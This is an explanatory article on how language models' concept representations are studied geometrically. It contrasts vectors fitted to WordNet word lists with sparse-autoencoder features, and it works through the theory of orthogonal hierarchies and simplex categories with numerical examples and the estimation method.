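# Studying the geometry of neural representations from labelled concepts or from discovered features

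## What does it mean to begin with labelled concepts rather than discovered features?

A neural network represents words, sentences and images as vectors, which are lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. People who study the geometry of these representations ask how the arrows lie relative to one another, for example whether "dog" points in nearly the same direction as "wolf", or whether "mammal" stands at some regular angle to "animal". Such regularities would be clues to how a network has organised what it learned, and might let engineers read or alter its behaviour with fairly simple linear algebra.

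A network does not come with a list of its concepts, so researchers must choose two and produce a vector for each before they can measure the angle between them. Some start with a labelled concept, which people have defined in advance with a list of words or examples, and estimate a vector for it. Others run an unsupervised method on the network, collect the directions it finds, called discovered features, and then work out what each one stands for.

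### How a language model turns text into scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector for each position in the text. Such a vector is an activation. The activation at the final position after the last layer is what the model uses to predict the next token; call it the context vector, and write it $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$. The model also holds an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary (about 256,000 of them in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google). The dot product of the two is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

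$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens. After the words "The zookeeper fed the", the log-odds of "tiger" against "teapot" are $\lambda(x)^\top(\gamma(\text{tiger}) - \gamma(\text{teapot}))$. The context affects that choice only through the inner product of $\lambda(x)$ with the difference between the two unembedding vectors, which is partly why so much of this research looks at differences.

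### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in spaces like these. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the current use of the phrase to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

The linear representation hypothesis is popular but imprecise, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things people mean by it. In the oldest version, a concept is the direction shared by the differences between paired word vectors. If you subtract the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen", and the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", the two results should be parallel, and their common direction is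 the concept male-to-female. In the second version, the direction is the weight vector of a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from an activation whether, for instance, the model is about to write French. In the third, adding the direction to an activation changes the concept in the output, for instance by switching it from English to French, without changing other concepts.

These three notions need not give the same direction. If the French texts in a data set were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect maleness, while the difference between "roi" and "king" would not. Park and colleagues prove that the three notions correspond under a suitable way of measuring angles, at least for concepts that can be expressed as pairs of words.

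Not every concept is a direction, either. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B are clear counterexamples to the strong form, because they arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues seem right to conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only once its author specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data.

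"Geometry" then covers the angles between concept vectors, their lengths, the subspaces that several of them span, and the shapes they form as corners, such as a triangle for three categories. Angles get most of the attention, but a model's behaviour does not determine them. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every token's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and every context's vector $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves all the dot products between contexts and tokens unchanged, and therefore all the probabilities, but it can greatly change the angles among the unembedding vectors. Researchers therefore have to choose how to measure angles before they can report a right angle. Work on labelled concepts usually uses a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal.

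*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies geometric quantities by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible $A$ preserves collinearity and the dimension of a subspace. $A$ preserves angles only if it rotates or reflects the space, with or without uniform scaling, and it preserves lengths only if there is no scaling.

### Finding "animal" from a word list

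A researcher who wants a vector for the concept "is an animal" can't use word pairs. "King" and "queen" differ only in sex, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines such a concept by the set of all words that fall under it, using sets from WordNet.

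WordNet is a lexical database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues built at Princeton from 1985 on. Miller (1995) describes in *WordNet* how the database groups words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, each of which stands for one meaning, and links the synsets by semantic relations. The most important link here is the is-a relation, which linguists call hyponymy. For example, a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. The relation is transitive, and a noun synset usually has only one parent, so the nouns form something close to a tree. The path up from "dog" goes through canine, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate before reaching animal.

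To get the animal words, the researcher starts at the animal synset and gathers every word in every synset below it. The resulting list contains every word in the mammal list, including "dog", so a computer can check that mammal is a child concept of animal. The researcher then fits a vector to the unembedding vectors of the listed words, looking for a direction on which animal words all score about equally high and other words score near zero. The same procedure gives vectors for mammal and bird, and the researcher can then measure angles. Park and colleagues' theory predicts right angles between levels of the hierarchy and simplices for categories.

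Before any of this measuring began, people decided that "animal" was a concept worth having and which words belong to it. Miller explains that WordNet includes the relations it does because they apply broadly throughout English and are familiar to users without advanced training in linguistics. Those are sensible reasons for a dictionary, but they have nothing to do with neural networks. Ambiguous words are another problem. About 17% of the words in WordNet have more than one sense, and a list of animals will contain "seal" and "crane", but the model has a single unembedding vector for each token, whichever sense a writer has in mind.

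Labelled concepts and their vectors can also come from other sources. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the weight vectors of independently trained probes, one per concept. Most earlier probing studies reported their probes' accuracy and discarded the weights.

### Finding "animal" without a word list

The other researcher has no list. She runs a large amount of text through the model, records the activations at some layer, often one in the middle, and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small separate network with two parts. An encoder turns each activation $h$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, $\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

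$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. No label enters anywhere. The directions $d_i$ form the dictionary, and a feature "fires" on a token when its number $f_i$ is above zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the activations reconstructed from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

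Researchers label the features only after the autoencoder has found them. They look up the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and if these mention otters, horses and wasps, they label the feature "animals". With millions of features nobody can do this by hand, so researchers use another language model to describe what the top passages have in common, then test whether the description predicts where the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. It fires on both mentions and pictures of the bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text.

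The researcher may not find a feature for animals. She might find one for cats instead, like the one Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) list in *Position* from an autoencoder trained on news headlines. Or she might find several dozen narrower features and no general one. She could not easily tell from the dictionary alone whether the model lacks a general animal direction or the autoencoder missed it.

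Starting from discovered features relies on assumptions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, give four that motivate this approach: the network computes features, each feature is a one-dimensional direction, an activation is the sum of the features present, and only a few are present at a time. They call three of these the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers who start from labelled concepts also look for directions, but the two approaches differ in who or what proposes the candidates.

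### From word analogies to autoencoders

Both approaches are older than current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks learn distributed representations of concepts, and Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis, an unsupervised method, to the hidden states of a small recurrent network.

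Word analogies, which use labelled concepts, made directions famous. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman in the vectors that a recurrent language model had learned. The result was less general than its fame suggests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark in 2016. Probes, which also use labelled concepts, followed mostly between 2016 and 2019. Researchers used them to catalogue what could be read from a layer's activations, from parts of speech to sentence length.

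The catalogue raised the question, posed by Peng and colleagues, of whether one could identify all the concepts that a model encodes. Examining neurons one at a time did not answer it, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s, was another approach. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial model within a year. Once collections of trained autoencoders were public, people could start to study the geometry of the dictionaries of features they had learned.

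### Why the order matters

Li and colleagues distinguish their study from earlier geometric work, including the work on right angles and categories, by saying that the earlier work used activation space, whereas "we use the SAE basis, which represents the model's atomic concept space" (an SAE is a sparse autoencoder). This identifies the right difference but slightly overstates it. The directions in an SAE's dictionary are also vectors in activation space, since they add up to activations. The claim that they are the model's atomic concepts is a hypothesis, and Li and colleagues themselves cite work by Bussmann and colleagues suggesting that such features are combinations of more basic ones. The studies differ in which vectors they examine and where in the model those vectors come from. Li and colleagues examine features from inside the network, whereas the animal vector above comes from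 the unembedding vectors at its end.

An experiment on the board game Othello shows how much results can depend on the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a small model that had learned from records of games. When they labelled each square by whether its stone was black or white, the probes were right only 62–75% of the time, which might have suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. When they relabelled the squares as "my stone" or "your stone", accuracy in one of the middle layers of the same network rose to 99%.

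When researchers start from discovered features, this problem arises from the size of the dictionary instead. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries before they get their own features. A small dictionary might therefore yield one feature for birds where a large one yields separate features for owls and penguins, and two researchers who measured the shape of "the bird features" with dictionaries of different sizes would be measuring different sets of points.

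Yao and colleagues give a reason to be careful when comparing an animal vector from one method with an animal vector from another. Changing the coordinates of activation space by a matrix $A$ turns a difference $v$ between two activations into $Av$, and it transforms a dictionary direction in the same way, but it turns a probe's weight vector $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$. All of these are lists of numbers of the same length, so a researcher can compute the cosine between any two, but the result depends on the coordinates unless the researcher has also justified a particular way of measuring angles. A comparison between vectors from different layers is meaningful only with an explicit map between the layers.

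The claim that "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal" strictly concerns two vectors fitted to two word lists, under one inner product, at the last layer of a model. Li and colleagues' finding that features which fire together also tend to lie close together concerns the columns of a dictionary learned from one layer's activations. Either claim could be true even if the other were false.

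## Why would a hierarchy be encoded as right angles and a category as a simplex?

Park and colleagues derive both shapes from assumptions about how a model can change the probabilities of words. If it can make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, certain concept vectors must meet at right angles. If it can also produce any mixture of mammals, birds and fish, the vectors for those three categories must form a triangle. Both results build on a theory of word pairs from the group's earlier paper.

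### Concepts that can vary independently

In the earlier paper, Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change on its own. The context sets the concept's value, and the value influences the next word. "He is the" and "She is the" give the male-to-female concept different values, which affect the choice between "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be switched from English to both French and Russian at once.

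Such a concept has one direction in the space of unembedding vectors and another in the space of context vectors. The unembedding direction, $\bar\gamma_W$, points from "king" to "queen". The context direction, $\bar\lambda_W$, points from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England". Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ to a context makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", so $\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W$ is positive. Adding it should not affect the choice between "king" and "roi", so $\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z$ is zero for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$.

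A causal inner product makes $\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\gamma_Z$ orthogonal whenever $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable. It is useful mainly because it matches $\bar\gamma_W$ to $\bar\lambda_W$. Taking the causal inner product with $\bar\gamma_W$ gives a positive number for $\bar\gamma_W$ and zero for every separable $\bar\gamma_Z$. These properties determine the direction $\bar\lambda_W$ if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. A change of coordinates then turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product. In the new coordinates, the vector from "king" to "queen" is also the vector to add to a context to get "queen" instead of "king". From here on, $g(y)$ and $\ell(x)$ stand for the token and context vectors in these coordinates.

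Many inner products make separable concepts orthogonal. An inner product on $d$ dimensions has $d(d+1)/2$ free parameters, and requiring $d$ separable concepts to be orthogonal fixes only $d(d-1)/2$ of them. That leaves $d$ parameters undetermined, or 2,048 in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the remaining inner products, and they take the simplest, which amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors.

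Whitening doesn't use a list of separable concepts, so the predicted right angles were not guaranteed. The group estimated directions for 27 concepts from word pairs in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and most pairs of directions were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions mostly made sense. The ten concepts about verbs were related to one another, as were the four about languages. Capitalisation was related to every language pair except French-to-Spanish, the only pair whose languages have similar rules for capitals. Interventions also worked roughly as the theory predicts. After "Long live the", pushing in the male-to-female direction made "queen" the model's top prediction and eventually drove "king" out of the top five. Pushing in the same direction did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

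This is decent evidence for the choice of inner product, although random directions are also nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) makes the reverse inference, treating an inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. That seems riskier because it assumes that whitening found the right inner product.

### A stricter definition for "is an animal"

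The concept "is an animal" has no word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has none either, and that a single pair can fit several concepts at once.

Park and colleagues work with word lists instead. The set of words that have attribute $w$ is written $\mathcal{Y}(w)$. A concept $z$ is subordinate to $w$ if $\mathcal{Y}(z)$ is contained in $\mathcal{Y}(w)$, as the mammal words are contained in the animal words. A choice between two values can also be subordinate. Dog-to-cat is subordinate to mammal because dogs and cats are both mammals, but dog-to-eagle is not subordinate to bird-to-mammal, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird.

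The earlier definition required a concept's vector to leave all causally separable concepts alone. That is too weak here. Mammal-to-bird is not causally separable from animal, since a word cannot be a bird without being an animal, so the old definition would accept an "animal" vector that also favoured mammals over birds. Definition 3 in the 2025 paper closes the gap. A vector $\bar\ell_W$ represents a concept $W$ if, for every context $\ell$ and every $\alpha > 0$,

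$$P(W=1 \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_W) > P(W=1 \mid \ell) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_W) = P(Z \mid \ell)$$

for every concept $Z$ that is either causally separable from $W$ or subordinate to it. For a subordinate choice such as mammal-to-bird, the second condition concerns the odds of one against the other.

Suppose a model has four dimensions and four words, one each for mammal, bird, fish and plant, so that each concept vector equals a word vector. The table gives the dot product of each word with each concept.

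| Word | animal (1, 1, 1, 0) | mammal (3, 0, 0, 0) | bird (0, 3, 0, 0) | fish (0, 0, 3, 0) | plant (0, 0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| robin (0, 3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| trout (0, 0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| oak (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Squared length of the concept vector | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose that after some context the model gives "dog" 20%, "robin" 10%, "trout" 10% and "oak" 60%. Adding the animal vector to the context adds 3 to the logits of the three animals and nothing to the logit of "oak". The odds of each animal against "oak" therefore grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and the probabilities become roughly 47%, 23%, 23% and 7%. "Dog" is still twice as likely as "robin", as Definition 3 requires. The vector (2, 1, 1, 0) would also make animals more likely, but it would add 6 to the logit of "dog"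 and only 3 to that of "robin", so it mixes animal with mammal.

### Every animal word scores the same

The constant column of 3s under "animal" follows from the definition. The choice between any two animal words, such as "dog" and "robin", can be treated as a concept subordinate to animal. Adding the animal vector therefore cannot change the odds between the two words, so they must have the same dot product with it. The same reasoning applies to any two non-animal words. An animal word must have a larger dot product than a non-animal word, because adding the vector has to make animals more likely overall. The dot products therefore take only two values across the whole vocabulary.

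The lower value can be set to zero. Subtracting one fixed vector from every token's vector shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one can put the origin wherever it is convenient. This gives Theorem 4. If $\bar\ell_W$ has length one and represents the concept with attribute $w$, there is a constant $b_w > 0$ such that

$$\bar\ell_W^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y}(w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

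So far the representation is only a direction, because any positive multiple of it satisfies Definition 3. Park and colleagues use the theorem to give it a length, namely $b_w$. Write $\bar\ell_w$ for the resulting vector. Its dot product with each word in the class is then $b_w^2$, which is also its squared length. In the example, the unit vector in the animal direction has a dot product of $\sqrt{3}$ with each animal word, so the animal vector gets length $\sqrt{3}$. That is the vector (1, 1, 1, 0), and the dot products become 3. (The published proof of the next theorem writes $b_w$ where the definition gives $b_w^2$, but the argument works either way.)

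The lengths matter because the next results are about differences between vectors. If the vectors for animal and mammal both had length one, the dot product of animal with (mammal − animal) would be about 0.58 − 1 = −0.42, so animal would not be perpendicular to that difference.

### Right angles between levels

Theorem 8 has four statements. The last one needs three nested levels, so we add the concept organism, with vector (¾, ¾, ¾, ¾), and the word "teapot", which is not an organism, at the origin.

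- A parent is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself. For animal and mammal, (1, 1, 1, 0) · (2, −1, −1, 0) = 0.
- A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children. For mammal and bird, (1, 1, 1, 0) · (−3, 3, 0, 0) = 0.
- The difference between two concepts is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them. For animal minus plant and bird minus mammal, (1, 1, 1, −3) · (−3, 3, 0, 0) = 0.
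- Successive differences down a chain are orthogonal. For animal minus organism and mammal minus animal, (¼, ¼, ¼, −¾) · (2, −1, −1, 0) = 0.

Adding the vector mammal minus animal to a context raises the logit of "dog" by 6, lowers those of "robin" and "trout" by 3, and leaves that of "oak" unchanged. The vector therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding the animal vector must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, a vector that does not affect a contrast is orthogonal to the contrast's own vector, so the animal vector is at a right angle to mammal minus animal, which is the parent–child statement.

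That last step needs the causal inner product. Theorem 4 by itself only proves that the animal vector is orthogonal to differences between animal words, such as "dog" minus "robin". The causal inner product also ensures that the difference between two concepts is a combination of differences between words. In the example, mammal minus animal is one third of the sum of ("dog" minus "robin") and ("dog" minus "trout").

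Without this property, the right angle can disappear while the model's output stays the same. For example, we can move "robin" to (3, 3, 0, 0) and change the context vectors to preserve every probability. The vectors that satisfy Theorem 4 are then (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) for mammal and (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0) for animal. All animal words still have the same dot product with the animal vector, and "oak" still has zero, but the angle between animal and mammal minus animal is now 120 degrees. Yao and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with making the choice of inner product explicit, because critics can then dispute that choice directly.

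The other three statements follow with little extra argument. Subtracting the parent–child statement for mammal from the one for bird shows that animal is orthogonal to bird minus mammal. Plant is also orthogonal to bird minus mammal, because the choice between a bird and a mammal involves only things that are not plants. Animal minus plant is therefore orthogonal to bird minus mammal. For the chain of organism, animal and mammal, organism is orthogonal to both animal minus organism and mammal minus organism, and so to their difference, mammal minus animal. Animal is also orthogonal to mammal minus animal, so animal minus organism is orthogonal to it too.

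The vector for a specific concept is therefore a sum of perpendicular pieces. Mammal is organism + (animal − organism) + (mammal − animal). The squared lengths of these pieces are 2.25, 0.75 and 6, which add up to 9, the squared length of mammal. Each step down the hierarchy adds a piece perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so more specific concepts have longer vectors.

### Are siblings similar?

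Park and colleagues also say that their theory predicts similar vectors for siblings, meaning concepts with the same parent, such as mammal and bird, because both vectors contain the animal vector. But this does not follow from the theorem. In the example, mammal is animal plus (2, −1, −1, 0), and bird is animal plus (−1, 2, −1, 0). The shared part contributes 3 to their dot product and the remaining parts contribute −3, so mammal and bird are orthogonal.

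Sibling concepts can have similar vectors. In a three-dimensional example, animal is (1, 0, 0), mammal is (1, 1, 0) and bird is (1, 0, 1), with the words "dog" at (1, 1, −1), "robin" at (1, −1, 1), "trout" at (1, −1, −1) and "oak" at the origin. Every word has the dot products that Theorem 4 requires for these three concepts, and animal is orthogonal to both mammal minus animal and bird minus animal. The cosine between the siblings, mammal and bird, is 0.5.

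However, consider the artificial concept "mammal or bird". Its word list is "dog" and "robin", and its vector is (⅔, ⅓, ⅓), which gives those two words the same dot product and the others zero. Mammal is a child of this concept, but the dot product of the parent with the child minus the parent is ⅓, and the right angle is gone. The problem is general. As long as the word vectors span the space, the vector for the union of two lists with no words in common is proportional to

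$$\frac{\bar\ell_1}{\lVert\bar\ell_1\rVert^2} + \frac{\bar\ell_2}{\lVert\bar\ell_2\rVert^2}$$

and it satisfies the parent–child statement only if $\bar\ell_1$ and $\bar\ell_2$ are orthogonal. If Theorem 8 applied to every word list that has an exact vector, then all concepts without shared words would be orthogonal, siblings included.

Sibling concepts can be similar while the right angles stay exact only if some word lists do not count as concepts. Most people would be willing to exclude "mammal or bird", but the definition of subordination gives no reason to, because it mentions only word lists. If siblings are similar in a real model, Theorem 8 cannot explain why.

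### Categories as simplices

A categorical concept has several values, such as mammal, bird and fish. Park and colleagues represent it as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners come from the vectors of the values. In the example, the polytope is a triangle with corners at (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0). The animal vector is perpendicular to this triangle and reaches it at its centre.

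The differences between the polytope's corners span a plane. All the words of one category project to the same point on that plane, and words outside the categories project to zero. In this example, "dog" projects to (2, −1, −1, 0) and "oak" to the origin. Adding a vector in that plane to a context therefore shifts the odds among mammals, birds and fish, but not the odds between two mammals or between two plants. Together with the right angles, this gives what Park and colleagues call a direct sum of polytopes. The line from plant to animal lies in one subspace, the triangle of animal classes in another perpendicular to it, and a shape for kinds of mammal in a third.

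Any set of values has a polytope, even {dog, sandwich, running}. Proposition 9 is a stronger claim about what Park and colleagues call natural categories. Suppose $k$ values are mutually exclusive and each way of dividing the probability among them occurs in some context. Then the $k$ vectors form a simplex, which has $k-1$ dimensions.

The proof starts with three values. If their vectors lay on a line, any movement along it that made the third value more likely would also change the odds between the first two. If the vectors form a triangle instead, moving towards one corner at right angles to the opposite side leaves the odds between the other two values unchanged. The result extends to more values by induction.

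Suppose, for instance, that "robin" lay halfway between "dog" and "trout", at (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0). Its logit would always be the average of theirs. Any context that made "dog" and "trout" equally likely would make "robin" just as likely as either, so the model could never be evenly torn between a dog and a trout while ruling out a robin. Underneath this is a count of dimensions. There are $k-1$ independent log-odds among $k$ values, and the model needs $k-1$ dimensions to set each of them freely. (A softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so no model literally produces every distribution, but all the strictly positive ones are enough.)

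The proposition doesn't imply that the simplex has equal sides or that its size relates to meaning, and almost any handful of points in a 2,048-dimensional space forms a simplex anyway. Park and colleagues seem to have given the result less weight over time. They presented the simplex as one of two main results in a workshop talk in July 2024, but the version they published in 2025 has the more general polytope in the main text and the simplex in an appendix. They again listed polytopes among their main results when they presented that version in April 2025.

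### What the theory takes for granted

The theorems assume that exact representations exist. Park and colleagues do not try to explain why a model would learn them, and they expect that training would rarely find perfect ones. An exact animal vector would need the right dot product with every token in Gemma-2B's large vocabulary, but it has only 2,048 coordinates. They expect the dot products for animal words to cluster around $b_w$ and those for other words to cluster around zero, with a spread that is small compared with $b_w$. But they do not prove a bound on how far approximate vectors may deviate from a right angle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) fairly describes the framework as postulating ideal vectors and treating deviations as noise. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine how large a deviation would count against it.

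The theory also covers only the final layer, because the proofs rely on the softmax formula that links context vectors to token vectors there. Lee and colleagues warn that using these results to justify claims about earlier layers goes beyond what anyone has proved. Evidence about those layers has to come from other methods, such as those *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses to recover parent–child relations from internal activations.

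Even at the final layer, keeping odds fixed does not keep probabilities fixed. In the earlier context, where "dog" has probability 20%, "robin" 10%, "trout" 10% and "oak" 60%, adding a third of bird minus mammal lowers the logit of "dog" by 3, raises that of "robin" by 3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of "oak" still drops from 60% to about 22%, because "robin" now takes up most of the total. Definition 3 allows this, since plant and mammal-to-bird cannot vary independently, but it means that the intervention changes more than the balance between mammals and birds.

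Three of the four authors have since criticised their own earlier approach in a similar way. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that a flat geometry cannot capture how these vectors encode meaning, and that adding a probe's weight vector to a context vector mixes two different types of object. Their alternative, dual steering, moves the probability-weighted average of the token vectors along the probe's direction. In Gemma-3-4B, it changed the intended concept with less effect on unrelated words. The right angles of Theorem 8 still hold despite this criticism because they concern odds, but they give less control over a model's output than they might seem to.

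Finally, this theory defines hierarchy as one word list containing another, regardless of what the words mean. The list {dog, sandwich, running} is subordinate to {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} in the same sense as mammal is to animal. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are interested in natural hierarchies, but the definition leaves the theory open to the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same shapes appear practically everywhere.

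Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that word lists leave out the attributes that make something a bird, such as having feathers and laying eggs. In his account, each attribute is a direction with a threshold, and a concept is the region of vectors that pass the thresholds for all the concept's attributes. An eagle is a kind of bird because it has all the attributes of a bird and some more, so the eagle region lies inside the bird region, and no right angle is needed. WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose them and decide which words have each one.

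## How are concept vectors estimated from WordNet, and do they behave as predicted?

A real model is unlikely to contain the exact concept vectors that Theorem 4 describes, so Park and colleagues fit an approximation for each of 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B. They check whether the vectors also work for words left out of the fit, and whether adding a vector to a context changes only the choices it should. The results of the first check are fairly convincing, but those of the second look stronger than they are.

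### Building the word lists

Park and colleagues start with all the words under a synset, then add plurals of nouns, tenses of verbs, and capitalised and lower-case versions, so "dog" also brings in "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs". They keep only words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Many words have two tokens, one that begins with a space and one that doesn't, and they use the one with the space because the model uses it for a whole word in running text. They then discard every synset with fewer than 50 words left, which leaves 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

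Park and colleagues also merge a parent and child into one concept if the parent has only one remaining child. If a child has several parents, they pick one for calculating the difference between child and parent.

The 50-word minimum leaves only 14 synsets below animal: domestic animal, young, chordate, invertebrate, aquatic vertebrate, bird, reptile, mammal, passerine, gallinaceous bird (chickens, turkeys and their relatives), carnivore, ungulate, and the odd-toed and even-toed ungulates. The word "dog" is in several of these synsets' word lists, but the experiment has no "dog" concept. "Vertebrate" is missing too, presumably because it was the only large synset under chordate and so was merged with it. The tests therefore cover broad classes of common words and provide little evidence about the fine branches of the tree, where most of WordNet's entries are.

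### Whitening the vocabulary

Before fitting anything, Park and colleagues transform the unembedding vectors so that the ordinary dot product can serve as the causal inner product:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ are the mean and covariance matrix of all 256,000 or so unembedding vectors. Each token counts once, so a common word has no more influence than a rare fragment of code.

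Subtracting the mean moves the centre of the cloud of vectors to the origin. Multiplying by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$ then divides the cloud's spread along each principal axis by the standard deviation along that axis, so the tokens end up equally spread along all of them.

The theory puts the origin at the point where words outside a concept score zero. Centring on the average token is a reasonable approximation, because nearly every token in the vocabulary is outside any given concept. *When Language Representations Interact* reuses the transformation and justifies the centring in the same way.

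After whitening, the vocabulary's scores along any direction of length one have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A group of words that averages 5 in some direction is therefore five standard deviations from the average token. Each of the 2,048 dimensions contributes an average of one to a vector's squared length, so the mean squared length is 2,048 and a typical vector is about 45 units long.

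The results depend a good deal on the inner product. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors but did not whiten them, the parent vectors were no longer at right angles to the child–parent differences.

### Fitting a vector to a list

The theory requires all animal words to score the same on the animal vector. The obvious estimate of that vector is the average of the animal words' vectors, but this average may point partly along a direction in which those vectors vary widely. Some animal words would then score much higher than others.

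Park and colleagues use a variant of linear discriminant analysis instead. The standard method looks for a direction that separates two groups of points, with a large distance between the groups and little variation within each. In the variant, only the words on the list enter the calculation, since centring has already put the rest of the vocabulary around zero. If $\mu$ is the mean of the listed words' vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance, the method looks for the direction $u$ that maximises

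$$\frac{(u^\top \mu)^2}{u^\top \Sigma\, u}$$

This is how Nava and Wyart describe the estimator in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. The numerator is the squared average score of the listed words, and the denominator is the variance of their scores. The solution, and the concept vector that Park and colleagues make from it, are

$$\tilde g_w = \frac{\Sigma^{\dagger}\mu}{\lVert \Sigma^{\dagger}\mu \rVert_2}, \qquad \bar\ell_w = (\tilde g_w^\top \mu)\,\tilde g_w$$

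where $\Sigma^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the inverse that also exists for matrices that have none. The first formula gives a direction of length one. The second gives it a length equal to the average score of the listed words along it, which matches the length that the theory assigns.

Suppose the animal words have mean (2, 2) in two dimensions, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Dividing each coordinate of the mean by the variance gives (0.5, 2), which is closer to the second axis, where the words vary less. Along the direction of this new vector, the words have mean 2.43 and standard deviation 1.08, a ratio of 2.24. Along the direction of the original mean, they have mean 2.83 and standard deviation 1.58, a ratio of 1.79. The fitted concept vector is about (0.59, 2.35).

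The difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$ in 2,048 dimensions. It has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but a fit that uses 70% of a 50-word synset has only 35 words to estimate them from. Thirty-five points can vary in at most 34 directions, so their sample covariance is zero in the other 2,014 because the sample is small. This sample covariance matrix has no inverse, and its pseudo-inverse would ignore all the directions with no measured variance.

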